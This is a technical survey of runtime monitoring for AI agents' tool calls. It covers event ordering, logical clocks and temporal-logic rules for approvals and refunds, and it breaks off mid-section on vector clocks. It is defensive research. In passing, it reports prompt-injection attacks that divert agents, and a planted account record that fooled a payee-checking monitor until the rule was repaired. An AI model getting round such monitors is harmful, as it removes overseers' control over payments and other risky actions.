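# Timestamps, event order and concurrency in the runtime monitoring of AI agents' tool calls

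## Tool calls as events, and why their order can be unknown

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model acts by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, send an email or pay out money. Runtime monitoring means checking what the agent does against written rules, either while it works or from its records afterwards. A typical rule is that somebody must approve a refund before anybody receives it. Many rules concern order or elapsed time, so checking them requires knowing the order of the steps and the time between them. When several calls run at once, or several machines each keep their own clock, the records are often not enough to determine this.

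### Calls, hosts and monitors

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a tool call as a five-step exchange. An application sends the model a request with a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is only text giving the name of a tool and its arguments. The application runs the matching code, sends the output back to the model, and receives either a final answer or more calls. The guide gives issuing refunds for lost orders as one example of what a tool might do. The host is the program that runs the agent, dispatches its calls and receives their results.

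A reply can hold more than one call. *W&D* (2026) defines parallel tool calling as the model generating a set of calls at one step instead of a single action. Running the calls together cuts the time spent waiting for results. OpenAI advises developers to assume that a reply will contain several calls. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* leaves the order of execution to the developer, who may run the calls of one turn together, one after another, or in any mixture. It suggests that tools with side effects might be better run in sequence, but a monitor cannot rely on every developer following this advice. Calls in one turn may also depend on each other. An earlier version of Anthropic's page acknowledged that the model might occasionally batch such calls, for example one that creates a resource and one that updates it. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues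 (2026), counts race conditions among the core bottlenecks once parallel calls change data. A race condition is a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two operations runs first.

Cooperating agents can have the same problem even without a parallel turn. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, constructs an example in which a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June from shared memory and spends several seconds drafting its request. Meanwhile the user, through another agent, moves the trip to 21 June. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th. No component has failed, and each agent's log looks reasonable. Finding the error requires knowing that the update made through one agent came between the other agent's read and its booking.

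A monitor is a program that checks an agent's run against a rule, using events, each of which records one step. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), for instance, an event contains a timestamp, the actor, the kind of step, the tool, its arguments and a set of labels. The software that produces these events sits between the agent's planner and the tools, so an agent that an attacker has diverted cannot falsify them. The events a monitor has for one run form a trace. The monitor extracts atoms from each event, which are yes-or-no statements such as "order 17 was approved", and compares them with the rule. It then gives a verdict of satisfied, violated or inconclusive. Some monitors, called gates, give their verdict before a call runs and can stop it.

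*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents, defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions. This definition suits an agent that makes one call at a time. With parallel calls or several agents, someone has to choose how to order the calls in the trace, and that choice can change the monitor's verdict.

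### Four moments in one call

A single call gives at least four moments by which a monitor could sort it. The host dispatches the call. The service carries it out, so that money moves or a record changes; this is the effect. The result returns to the host. Finally, a record of the call arrives at the monitor, perhaps much later if the service sends its logs in batches. Consider three calls, A, B and C, that a host dispatches in one turn, with times in milliseconds on an imaginary perfect clock:

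| Call | Dispatch | Effect at the service | Return of the result | Arrival of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90 | 100 | 300 |
| B | 5 | 40 | 140 | 160 |
| C | 10 | 60 | 70 | 400 |
| Resulting order | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | B, A, C |

Ordinary delays caused the four columns to show four different sequences. Call A waited in a queue at its service, B's result came back by a slow route, and C's service sent its logs late. A rule that B must come before A holds in only two of the four sequences.

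Which column matters depends on the rule. A rule about money leaving an account concerns the effect, but the host cannot see when the effect happens. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents that use tools, shows what a host can record. It emits a permission event before a call starts and a closing event when the call completes, fails or is cancelled. A successful call takes effect somewhere between the two events. For B in the table, that range is 135 milliseconds long and also contains the effects of A and C.

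The conversation history is no better a guide to the order of events. Anthropic requires the host to return all the results of a turn in one message, each with the identifier of its call, so the history may not preserve even the order in which the results came back. Khan found that effects occurred out of order in practice in ToolNode, the component that executes tool calls in the agent framework LangGraph. Khan calls this tool-effect reordering, and a sequencer that imposes an order on the commits removed it.

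The services could supply the missing moment, but each has records only of its own part. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, a server has no access to other servers or to the whole conversation, which stays with the host. For some tools, even the host cannot observe the dispatch. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes server tools, which the provider runs internally before it returns a response that already incorporates the results. A monitor that needs all four moments must therefore combine records from several machines, each with its own clock.

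### Happened-before and compatible orders

Computer scientists met this problem long before language models. Leslie Lamport's answer of 1978, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, was to begin with the order that follows from the way a system works, without reading any clock. His relation, happened-before, applies to processes that each perform their own events one at a time and send each other messages. Three clauses define it, with a → b for "a happened before b":

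1. If a and b are events in the same process and a comes first there, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two different events a and b are concurrent if neither a → b nor b → a. This means that no chain of steps and messages leads from one to the other, so neither could have influenced the other. Concurrent events can occur at different times.

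Suppose an agent makes four calls, each to a different service. Call K looks up an order. After K returns, call L looks up the refund policy for the item K found. In its next turn, the agent issues calls M and N in parallel. M writes a note on the customer's account, and N sends the customer an email.

K and L are a sequential pair, as the clauses show. K takes effect in the order service's process before the service sends its reply (clause 1), and the service sends the reply before the host receives it (clause 2). The host receives the reply before it dispatches L (clause 1), and it dispatches L before the policy service receives the call (clause 2). The policy service receives the call before L takes effect (clause 1). By clause 3, K's effect therefore happened before L's. The same reasoning puts L's effect before those of M and N.

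The effects of M and N are concurrent, whatever the order of their dispatches. The host is one process, so the two dispatches have an order, and it may well dispatch M a millisecond before N. But it dispatches N without waiting for M's result, and the notes service sends no message to the mail service, so no chain of events leads from M's effect to N's.

A compatible order is a sequence of all the events that is consistent with happened-before and with what is known about the clocks. Four effects can be ordered in 24 ways, and happened-before rules out all but two: K, L, M, N and K, L, N, M. Clocks may rule out one more. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (Ganguly, Xue and colleagues, 2022), which covers monitoring transactions that span several blockchains, adds a clause to the three in Lamport's definition of happened-before. It assumes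 a skew bound ε, the largest difference between any two clocks at the same moment, and treats one event as earlier than another if its timestamp plus ε is less than the other's timestamp. If ε is one second and M's timestamp is a minute earlier than N's, only K, L, M, N remains.

Sending both calls to one service would not necessarily restore their order. Under the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), any request can go to any instance of a server, so two calls to the same payment service may run on two machines. A host can establish the order by starting each call only after the previous result has returned. *Agentao* runs independent tools in parallel but serializes calls to the same tool instance.

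In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) apply Lamport's happened-before relation to agents. Events within one agent, user or service follow its local order, a message precedes whatever its recipient does after observing it, and a tool call precedes its result. Their system, FORGE, builds a graph from these relations and checks it before an action runs. They prefer a graph to a log because a rule often depends on what could have influenced an action, and an earlier log entry may have had no influence on it.

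### The running example: refunds and approvals

A shop uses two agents. The support agent deals with customers and obtains approvals from an approval service. The payments agent issues refunds through a payment service. Each service stamps its effects with its own clock, and each clock has an error of plus or minus 100 ms, so the true time of an event lies within 100 ms of its stamp on either side. The shop has three rules:

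- R1: every refund follows an approval of the same order.
- R2: that approval is at most 60 seconds old at the time of the refund.
- R3: there are at most two refunds in any 10 seconds.

R1 is about order alone. R2 and R3 are metric constraints, which limit elapsed time or the number of events in a window of time. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time, can make all three exact. The data are these:

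| Case | Approval | Refund | Rule in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 17 | stamped 12:00:00.250 | stamped 12:00:00.400 | R1 |
| Order 18 | stamped 12:01:00.000 | stamped 12:01:59.900 | R2 |
| Orders 19 to 21 | not at issue | three refunds, dispatched in parallel in one turn | R3 |

Order 17 appears compliant because its approval is stamped 150 ms before its refund. But the stamps would also fit a refund at 12:00:00.300 and an approval at 12:00:00.350, which would put the refund first. For order 18, the stamps are 59.9 seconds apart, so it is certain which event came first, but the exact interval is uncertain. The combined error of the two clocks allows anything from 59.7 to 60.1 seconds, and the limit of R2 falls within that range.

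Orders 19 to 21 are different because R3 only counts refunds. The three refunds could have taken effect in any of six sequences, but if all three did so within 10 seconds, the shop broke the rule whatever the sequence. Which refund came third is still unknown, and this matters for a gate that should have let the first two through and stopped the third. A monitor that has only the dispatches also can't tell whether a refund took effect, because a dispatched refund may have failed or may still be waiting in a queue.

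### Sound and inconclusive verdicts

A verdict of satisfied or violated is sound if it is correct for every compatible order and every completion of the trace that the evidence allows, and unsound otherwise. A completion is the trace plus events that the monitor has not yet received but cannot rule out. The verdict is inconclusive if the evidence allows both an order or completion that satisfies the property and one that violates it.

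Soundness depends on whether the evidence justifies the verdict, so an unsound verdict can still be true. A monitor that sorts order 17 by its stamps and reports "satisfied" may well be right, but those two stamps alone don't rule out the opposite. The same goes for a monitor that passes order 18 because 59.9 is less than 60. On the stamps alone, the correct verdict in both cases is "inconclusive". A monitor that always returned "inconclusive" would never be unsound but would be useless, so a designer must also consider how often the monitor gives a definite verdict when the evidence is sufficient.

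Ganguly and colleagues evaluate a rule on every trace that the partial order and the clocks permit, and collect the results in a set. If the set holds a single value, that value is the verdict. In one of their examples, the skew bound is 2 time units, and the rule requires condition a to hold until b occurs, which must happen within 6 units. The same records permit one trace in which b occurs at time 4 and a ends at time 5, which satisfies the rule, and another in which a ends at 4 and b occurs at 5, which violates it. The set therefore contains both results.

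Doubt of this kind has three causes, and they call for different remedies.

One reason the order can be unknown is concurrency. If no chain of messages links an approval to a refund, the happened-before relation cannot order them, however complete the logs are. In other cases, the chain existed but nobody recorded it. If the support agent passed the approval of order 17 to the payments agent, and the payments agent acted on that message, the approval came first, whatever the timestamps show. Vector clocks, which are lists of counters that travel with messages, can preserve this evidence. If there was no message, better logging cannot establish the order, and only physical clocks or a change in how the host runs its calls can help.

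Inexact clocks are another cause, and they are the only problem for order 18. Proving that the approval came first would not settle whether the order satisfies R2, because R2 depends on the number of seconds elapsed. If the error on each clock were only 10 ms, the same timestamps would allow at most 59.92 seconds, and "satisfied" would be sound. Rutgers University's course notes *Logical clocks* add that many events in a large system may share one timestamp, and that time-of-day timestamps can put concurrent events in the wrong order.

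The remaining cause is a record that has not arrived. Suppose the payment service reports the refund for order 17 at once, but the approval service's log arrives ten seconds late. During those ten seconds the trace contains a refund and no approval, just as it would if nobody had approved the order, so a verdict of "violated" would be unsound. Perfect clocks would not solve this problem, nor would a complete account of the messages received so far. The monitor has to wait until the record arrives or the approval service signals that it has nothing more to send.

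## Writing rules about order and elapsed time

A monitor cannot check the rule "somebody must approve a refund before anybody receives it" until someone decides which records count as approvals and refunds, which approval belongs to which refund, and how old an approval may be. To express the rule in temporal logic, its writer must make these decisions explicit. The resulting formula is either true or false on any log whose events have a known order.

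### From a sentence to a formula

For temporal logic, a log is a sequence of positions numbered from 0. Each position i has a timestamp t(i), which never decreases from one position to the next, and a set of atoms that are true there. Two operators look back over the log from position i:

- ONCE p is true at i if p is true at some position j, where j is either i itself or an earlier position.
- p SINCE q is true at i if q is true at such a position j and p is true at every position after j, up to and including i.

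The SINCE operator suits permissions that somebody can withdraw. The formula "(NOT revoke) SINCE approve" is true if somebody has given approval and nobody has revoked it afterwards. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses the operator in a building-control rule that permits a setpoint above 28 only if somebody has switched maintenance mode on and nobody has switched it off since.

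Both operators can take a time window in brackets. ONCE[0 s, 60 s] p is true at i if p is true at some position j ≤ i and t(i) − t(j) is between 0 and 60 seconds. A window on SINCE limits the age of q in the same way. Temporal logic with such windows is called metric temporal logic (MTL).

MTL has no way to match an approval to its refund. If "refund" and "approve" are simple atoms, the formula "refund IMPLIES ONCE approve" accepts a refund for order 18 because somebody once approved order 17. Metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL, adds data to the atoms and lets a formula quantify over the data. With o for an order number, the shop's rules become:

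```
R1:  ALWAYS FORALL o. refund(o) IMPLIES ONCE approve(o)
R2:  ALWAYS FORALL o. refund(o) IMPLIES ONCE[0 s, 60 s] approve(o)
R3:  ALWAYS (CNT o. ONCE[0 s, 10 s] refund(o)) ≤ 2
```

CNT o counts the values of o for which the formula after it is true, so R3 as written counts orders. Two refunds for the same order within ten seconds would count once. If that can happen, each refund needs its own identifier, and the rule should count those identifiers.

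MonPoly, the MFOTL monitor that Kekatos and colleagues used, takes a formula that describes a violation of the rule. For R1 this is "refund(o) AND NOT ONCE approve(o)". At each position, MonPoly computes the order numbers that make the formula true and reports each as a violation. The atom refund(o) limits the search to orders in the log. Without it, the formula would be useless, because it would be true of infinitely many numbers that nobody ever approved.

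All three rules depend only on earlier events, so events after a refund cannot change whether that refund was compliant. If a rule instead requires a confirmation after every refund, a missing confirmation may still arrive until the run ends. This is one reason some monitors use a third truth value.

### The rules on an ordered log

Suppose for now that the clocks are perfect, so the timestamps for orders 17 and 18 are the true times. The log below adds times for the three parallel refunds, which somebody approved together five seconds earlier.

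| Position | Time | Atoms | Age of approval (R2) | Refunds in last 10 s (R3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12:00:00.250 | approve(17) | | 0 |
| 1 | 12:00:00.400 | refund(17) | 0.15 s | 1 |
| 2 | 12:01:00.000 | approve(18) | | 0 |
| 3 | 12:01:59.900 | refund(18) | 59.9 s | 1 |
| 4 | 12:03:00.000 | approve(19), approve(20), approve(21) | | 0 |
| 5 | 12:03:05.000 | refund(19) | 5.00 s | 1 |
| 6 | 12:03:05.040 | refund(20) | 5.04 s | 2 |
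| 7 | 12:03:05.090 | refund(21) | 5.09 s | 3 |

R1 holds because every refund has an approval for the same order at an earlier position. R2 also holds because no approval is more than 60 seconds old when its refund takes effect. R3 fails at position 7. If the refund for order 18 had taken effect 0.2 seconds later, its approval would have been 60.1 seconds old, and R2 would have failed while R1 still held.

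A monitor can check these rules without rereading the log at each step. For R1, it keeps the set of approved orders. For R2, it keeps the time of each order's latest approval, because if that approval is outside the window, all earlier ones are too. For R3, it keeps only the refunds from the last ten seconds. This approach depends on events reaching the monitor in the right order.

### What the formula leaves open

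The formulas do not determine when an atom becomes true. A tool call has several possible moments, and when calls overlap, the choice between them can reverse a verdict. Consider two calls for another order, number 22, with times in milliseconds on a perfect clock:

| | Dispatch | Effect | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve(22) | 0 | 80 | 120 |
| refund(22) | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| Verdict on R1 | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

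The money left 30 ms before the approval took effect. A monitor that reads both atoms at dispatch, or both at return, would miss this.

A host that observes only dispatches and returns can do better by making approve(o) true when the approval returns and refund(o) true when it dispatches the refund. Each call takes effect between its dispatch and its return. A verdict of "satisfied" is therefore sound, because an approval that returns before the host dispatches the refund must have taken effect before the refund did.

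A "violated" verdict under this reading is not sound. For order 22, the host dispatched the refund at 10 and received the approval at 120, so the verdict is "violated", which happens to be correct. But the verdict would be the same if the approval had taken effect first, at 50, and the refund at 80. The host's records prove that the refund came first only if the refund returned before the host dispatched the approval. If the two calls overlap, the records can't prove either order, and the sound verdict is "inconclusive".

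Rules that count events have a similar difficulty. If R3 counts dispatches, it includes refunds that later failed, but if it counts returns, it misses any refund whose reply was lost after the money moved. Separate names for the atoms, such as refund_sent and refund_paid, at least show readers which moment a rule concerns.

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) uses dispatch. Its monitor, Oroboro, evaluates its atoms whenever Google's Agent Development Kit signals that a tool call is about to start, and time advances one step per signal. One rule requires that after a transfer to a greeting agent, the next call delivers the greeting and the call after that transfers control back. In ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, the system kept every rule. With a small Llama model in two of the agents, it occasionally broke one. Counting steps works here because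 the agents take turns. If calls could overlap, an unrelated lookup might occupy the next step and cause a false alarm. ONCE without a window is safer against such false alarms because extra steps don't affect it.

The word "before" is ambiguous too. Suppose the approval of order 17 took effect first, but no message about it reached the payments agent, which issued the refund anyway. As a rule about time, R1 holds. As a rule that agents must act on approvals, it fails. The log needs another atom for this reading, such as informed(a, o), which becomes true when agent a learns that somebody has approved order o:

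```
ALWAYS FORALL a, o. refund(a, o) IMPLIES ONCE informed(a, o)
```

Here refund(a, o) should become true at dispatch, because an agent that learns of the approval while the refund is already in progress did not base the refund on it. This version is stricter than R1, because an agent can receive a genuine report of an approval only after the approval has happened. Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE system checks rules about what an agent has seen.

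Rule writers must also decide how to treat equal timestamps. In a log that keeps only whole seconds, the approval and the refund of order 17 both have the timestamp 12:00:00. MFOTL allows several positions to share a timestamp, and ONCE then follows the order of positions, so R1 holds if the approval happens to come first in the file. R1 also holds if the logging software puts both atoms at one position, because ONCE includes the present. R2 would fail on either log if its window were (0 s, 60 s], because the round bracket excludes an age of exactly zero. None of these results shows which event came first, so the verdict should be "inconclusive" if the tie comes from a coarse clock.

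The choice of bracket also matters at the far end of the window. R2 permits an approval that is "at most" 60 seconds old, so its window includes 60. A rule that says "less than" needs [0 s, 60 s), which excludes 60. Kekatos and colleagues, for example, describe one rule as requiring consent less than 24 hours old, but their formula uses the window [0, 24], which also accepts consent exactly 24 hours old. For R3, refunds at 0, 5 and 10 seconds break the rule if the window includes its far end and comply with it otherwise.

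Cutting timestamps to whole seconds also widens a time window. An approval at 12:01:00.000 and a refund at 12:02:00.900 then appear to be 60 seconds apart, so R2 accepts an approval that is really 60.9 seconds old. With this window, cutting the timestamps never makes R2 reject an approval that is recent enough, because if the true age is at most 60 seconds, the difference between the cut timestamps is also at most 60 seconds.

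### What recorded agent runs can support

Kekatos and colleagues tested rules of this kind on runs that other researchers had recorded. They converted each run into a log and ran an unmodified MonPoly on it. Their main material came from three collections. In AgentDojo, text planted in emails and other tool outputs is meant to divert an agent from its task. STAC contains 483 chains of calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step. R-Judge has 571 agent records labelled for safe or unsafe behaviour.

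The team wrote five general rules similar to R1. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending information out, or operating a device. Keywords in the tools' names determined the type of each call. The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o without any defence:

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
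| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | no harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Three other monitors flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly. One of them, VeriMon, has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and another, DejaVu, uses a different method. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to a programming error in MonPoly.

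But temporal logic contributed little to these detection rates. No AgentDojo run records an approval, so the condition "ONCE approve" is never true and the monitor flags every call of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. Flagging every such call also causes the false alarms, since harmless tasks involve payments and emails too. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

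Extracting approvals more accurately would not help with AgentDojo, because its user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. By contrast, the policy for customer-service runs in τ-bench, another benchmark, requires the agent to get confirmation before it changes data, and 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs (52.5%) contain explicit permission before such a change. In STAC the corresponding figure is 3 of 483.

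The study also shows how easily atoms can go wrong. The formulas were correct, but an early keyword list contained "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matches "slack". The monitor therefore treated calls such as invite_user_to_slack as approvals and ignored every risky action that followed in the run. Correcting this and a related error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Rules that quantified over data made a difference where the records contained the necessary data. For the banking tasks, the team replaced the general rule on payments with one that flags a payment only if the payee had never appeared in the account data. False alarms fell from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none.

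The more precise rule created a new weakness, because an attacker can write into the data that the monitor reads. One planted line formatted as an account record made the monitor accept the attacker as a known payee in 94.0% of the 403 attacks it had flagged. The team then required that a payee come from the result of a lookup the agent itself had made, which stopped the trick without changing detection.

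However, the published formula for this repair requires the answer to come immediately after the lookup in the log. This works when calls run one at a time, but when two lookups are in progress, the second request or the other answer may come in between. A version for parallel calls would have to match each answer to its lookup by an identifier.

None of the three collections contains real timestamps. They preserve only the order of calls, so nobody can use them to test R2, R3 or any other rule about elapsed time. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future collections record twelve fields for each event. Seven describe the step itself: its time, actor, tool, kind of action, object, recipient and source. Two identifiers link the event to an approval and to a session, and two more fields hold the state before and after the step. The last field is a trust domain, which helps a monitor separate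 trusted tool results from text an attacker could have planted.

These fields would be enough for R1 to R3 if calls ran one at a time, but they are not enough for overlapping calls. Each event has one timestamp, and no field shows whether it marks dispatch, effect or return. No call identifier connects a dispatch to its result, and no field gives the clock's error.

To show what timed rules could do, the team had to write its own logs, with timestamps in whole hours. Each rule below gives different verdicts on the same kind of action, and only the elapsed time differs:

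| Rule | Accepted | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| T1: an export needs consent from the last 24 hours | exports at hours 12 and 60, after consent at hours 0 and 50 | export at hour 48 |
| T2: at most two operations of a device within 6 hours | operations at hours 30, 33 and 40 | third operation at hour 5, after those at hours 0 and 2 |
| T3: an execution needs authorisation from the last 8 hours | executions at hours 6 and 48, after authorisation at hours 0 and 44 | execution at hour 40 |

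T1 and T3 have the form of R2, and T2 has the form of R3. MonPoly gave the intended verdict in every case, and also on 1,400 artificial traces that included cases just inside and just outside each window. Because the team wrote both the rules and the logs, these results confirm that the operators work as defined. They don't show how often real agents break such rules, or how a monitor handles events whose order is in doubt.

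### Treating a run as one sequence

Two recent systems enforce ordering rules on agents while they work, and both assume that a run is a single sequence of calls.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is generating it. Developers write rules with predicates such as Before, After and Seq. In this language, R1 is:

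```
Before(refund(order = o1), True, approve(order = o2), o1 == o2)
```

The rule is true if every refund has an approval of the same order at a strictly earlier position. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and translates both the trace and the rules into first-order logic. The constraint solver Z3 then checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call and the model tries again. Agent-C can return an open-weight model to an earlier point in the generated text, but it has to send a new prompt to a model behind a commercial interface.

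Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, and on 17 adversarial tasks for each domain. With Agent-C, all five models followed the policies in every run, as one would expect from a system that blocks every call its rules forbid. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail policy in 93.0% of ordinary tasks but only 23.5% of adversarial ones. The share of tasks completed within policy is more informative. On ordinary retail tasks, Agent-C raised it from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 25.5% to 53.3% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. On airline tasks, however, Qwen3-32B completed 38.7% with a simpler rule system called AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C. The checks also lengthened the average ordinary task with Qwen3-32B to 480 seconds, from 333 for the unrestricted agent.

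ContrAgent, the system in Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, uses linear temporal logic on finite traces. The operators next, eventually, always and until refer forward in the trace. An ordering rule like R1, without the order numbers, becomes "(NOT refund) UNTIL approve, or ALWAYS NOT refund". ContrAgent turns each formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the trace one position at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. This rule needs three states, and the automaton starts in a waiting state. An approval moves it to a state in which the rule holds whatever happens later, and a refund before any approval moves it to one in which the rule is permanently violated. If the run ends while the automaton is still waiting, nobody received a refund and the rule holds.

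Counters outside the automaton handle amounts and numbers of calls. The logic has no quantifier over orders, but ContrAgent can compare an argument with a value it stored earlier. It can also test how long ago an event occurred, using a timestamp from the host software. Xiao and colleagues describe this test as an extension of the program outside their formal model, so ContrAgent can check R2 in practice, but their definitions do not cover it. Agent-C's order predicates compare only positions, so they cannot express R2 directly.

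In the main live test, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked through customer-service procedures in seven domains. Success means completing a permitted task, and safety means blocking a forbidden one:

| Condition | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

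When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the same benchmark, the rules caught about 75%. The team attributes nearly all the misses to requirements that no rule covered. On R-Judge, ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe records, while the general rules of Kekatos and colleagues found 23.6%. Much of this difference must come from the rules themselves, since Xiao and colleagues derived theirs from R-Judge's own list of risks. Order is worth checking even when a task ends well. In their replays of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of the telecom runs where it reached the correct final state.

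All these results depend on how well the policy is translated into formulas. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated English into PDDL, a language for planning problems, with the correct meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases. Agent-C reports a more hopeful result, in which rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the retail policy gave Qwen3-8B the same scores as handwritten rules. This result covers only one policy and one agent, and the generated rules tended to include extra checks. ContrAgent translates each generated formula back into English so that a person can review it.

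Even a perfect translation cannot restore information that the trace lacks. Agent-C and ContrAgent both give a call one position and add the result to that position later. For order 22, the host could wait for the approval to return before dispatching the refund, or it could dispatch both calls together and the refund could take effect first. Both runs would produce finished traces with the same calls and results in the same positions. No rule about the order or results of the calls could distinguish the two runs, so a later replay would have to accept both or reject both.

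A gate has a little more information. In the parallel run, the approval has not yet returned a result when the host is about to dispatch the refund, and a rule could require one. This is the earlier strict reading, which counts the approval when it returns, and it forces the host to make the calls one after the other. Agent-C can also query the tools' state before a call. But Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes this state, which is not safe when several agents use the same services.

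Recording each call's dispatch and return at separate positions in the trace would show where calls overlap. The trace would then accurately order what one host observed, although each call's effects would still occur somewhere between its dispatch and return. This is not enough for several agents, because ContrAgent treats other agents as part of the environment and gives their actions no positions in the trace. In the shop, the support agent's approval would appear in the payments agent's trace only as a change in the information available to that agent, and the change might not occur at the time of the approval.

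A designer can find out which rules are at risk by swapping neighbouring events that may be concurrent and evaluating each rule again. Swapping the refunds for orders 19 to 21 does not change the verdict on R3. Swapping the approval and the refund of order 22 does change the verdict on R1, and a monitor that receives only one of the two sequences does not indicate that its verdict depends on the order.

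## Recording which event came first

While the host ran the calls for order 22, it had information showing whether they overlapped, and a few extra fields in the trace would have preserved it. Nobody can add those fields afterwards, so the developers of the host and the services have to decide in advance what to record.

### What to record during a call

Every record of a call needs the call's identifier, so that a monitor can match the host's record of a refund with the payment service's. *Agentao* gives each proposed call a stable identifier for this purpose, since model providers represent calls in different ways. The identifier must also stay the same across retries. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a host that loses a request under the July revision of the protocol resends it with a new request id. If the first request did reach the payment service, the service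 may have paid the refund twice. To detect this, a monitor needs both the call's identifier and the request id of each attempt.

A monitor needs to record a call's dispatch and return as separate events, with a status for the return. In the base specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a result of type "complete" contains the final content, while "input_required" means that the server needs more information before it can finish. The approval service might answer approve(17) with a question about the amount. A monitor that sets the atom to true on every return would then count an approval that nobody had given.

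Each source should number its events in the order it performs them. These sequence numbers preserve the order even if the source's clock jumps backwards or gives two events the same timestamp, and a missing number reveals a missing record. A source has to be something that performs one event at a time, so a payment service running on three machines needs three sequences.

The identifier of the model's turn shows which calls the model issued together. Two calls from the same turn cannot depend on each other's results, because the model wrote both before either ran. If the host waits for all the results of a turn before it requests the next turn, every call in turn 5 comes after every return in turn 4. The identifier of the parent step that started a sub-agent shows that all of the sub-agent's events came after that step.

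Messages between agents need identifiers too. The sender's host records the identifier when it sends the message, and the recipient's host copies it into the record of the receipt. Without this link, happened-before cannot order events in the support agent's log relative to events in the payments agent's log.

### Lamport clocks

Logical clocks record some of this evidence in the timestamp itself. Order 17, for example, involves three processes: S, the support agent's host; A, the approval service; and P, the payments agent's host. S obtains the approval from A and then informs P, which dispatches the refund. For each event, the table lists a reading from the process's own clock, in milliseconds after 12:00:00, and three logical timestamps. P's clock is 90 ms slow, which is within an error of ±100 ms.

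| Event | Step | Own clock | Lamport | Vector (S, A, P) | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | S dispatches approve(17) | 205 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (205, 0) |
| A1 | A receives the call | 245 | 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (245, 0) |
| A2 | The approval takes effect | 250 | 3 | (1, 2, 0) | (250, 0) |
| A3 | A sends the result | 255 | 4 | (1, 3, 0) | (255, 0) |
| S2 | S receives the result | 290 | 5 | (2, 3, 0) | (290, 0) |
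| S3 | S sends P a message about the approval | 295 | 6 | (3, 3, 0) | (295, 0) |
| P1 | P opens the customer's refund request | 90 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (90, 0) |
| P2 | P receives the message from S | 230 | 7 | (3, 3, 2) | (295, 1) |
| P3 | P dispatches refund(17) | 235 | 8 | (3, 3, 3) | (295, 2) |

The clocks in Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* are only counters, one for each process. They follow two rules:

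1. At each event of its own, including the sending of a message, a process adds 1 to its counter and gives the event the new value.
2. Every message carries the value of its sending. The recipient takes the larger of that value and its own counter, adds 1, and gives the result to the receipt.

At P2, for example, P's counter is 1 and the message carries 6, so the receipt gets 7. The rules guarantee that if a happened before b, then a has the smaller number. The approval happened before the dispatch of the refund, and their numbers are 3 and 8.

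An event with a lower Lamport number did not necessarily happen before one with a higher number. Suppose P had dispatched the refund at P1, without waiting for any message. The dispatch would have the number 1, and sorting by Lamport numbers would put it before the approval. If P had first handled ten events unrelated to the approval, the dispatch would have the number 11, and sorting would put it after the approval. Those ten events should not change the verdict on R1.

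Lamport used the numbers to put all events into a single sequence, with a fixed ranking of the processes to break ties. This works well when processes only have to agree on an order, for instance to decide which of them may use a shared resource next. But a monitor has to find out which events must have come before others, and if it picks an arbitrary order for concurrent events, its verdict can be unsound.

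### Vector clocks

A vector clock keeps one counter for every process. Anderson (2007), in *The meaning of “time” in a distributed system*, dates the idea to Mattern's work of 1989. The rules resemble Lamport's:

1. At each event of its own, a process adds 1 to its own entry and gives the event a copy of the whole vector.
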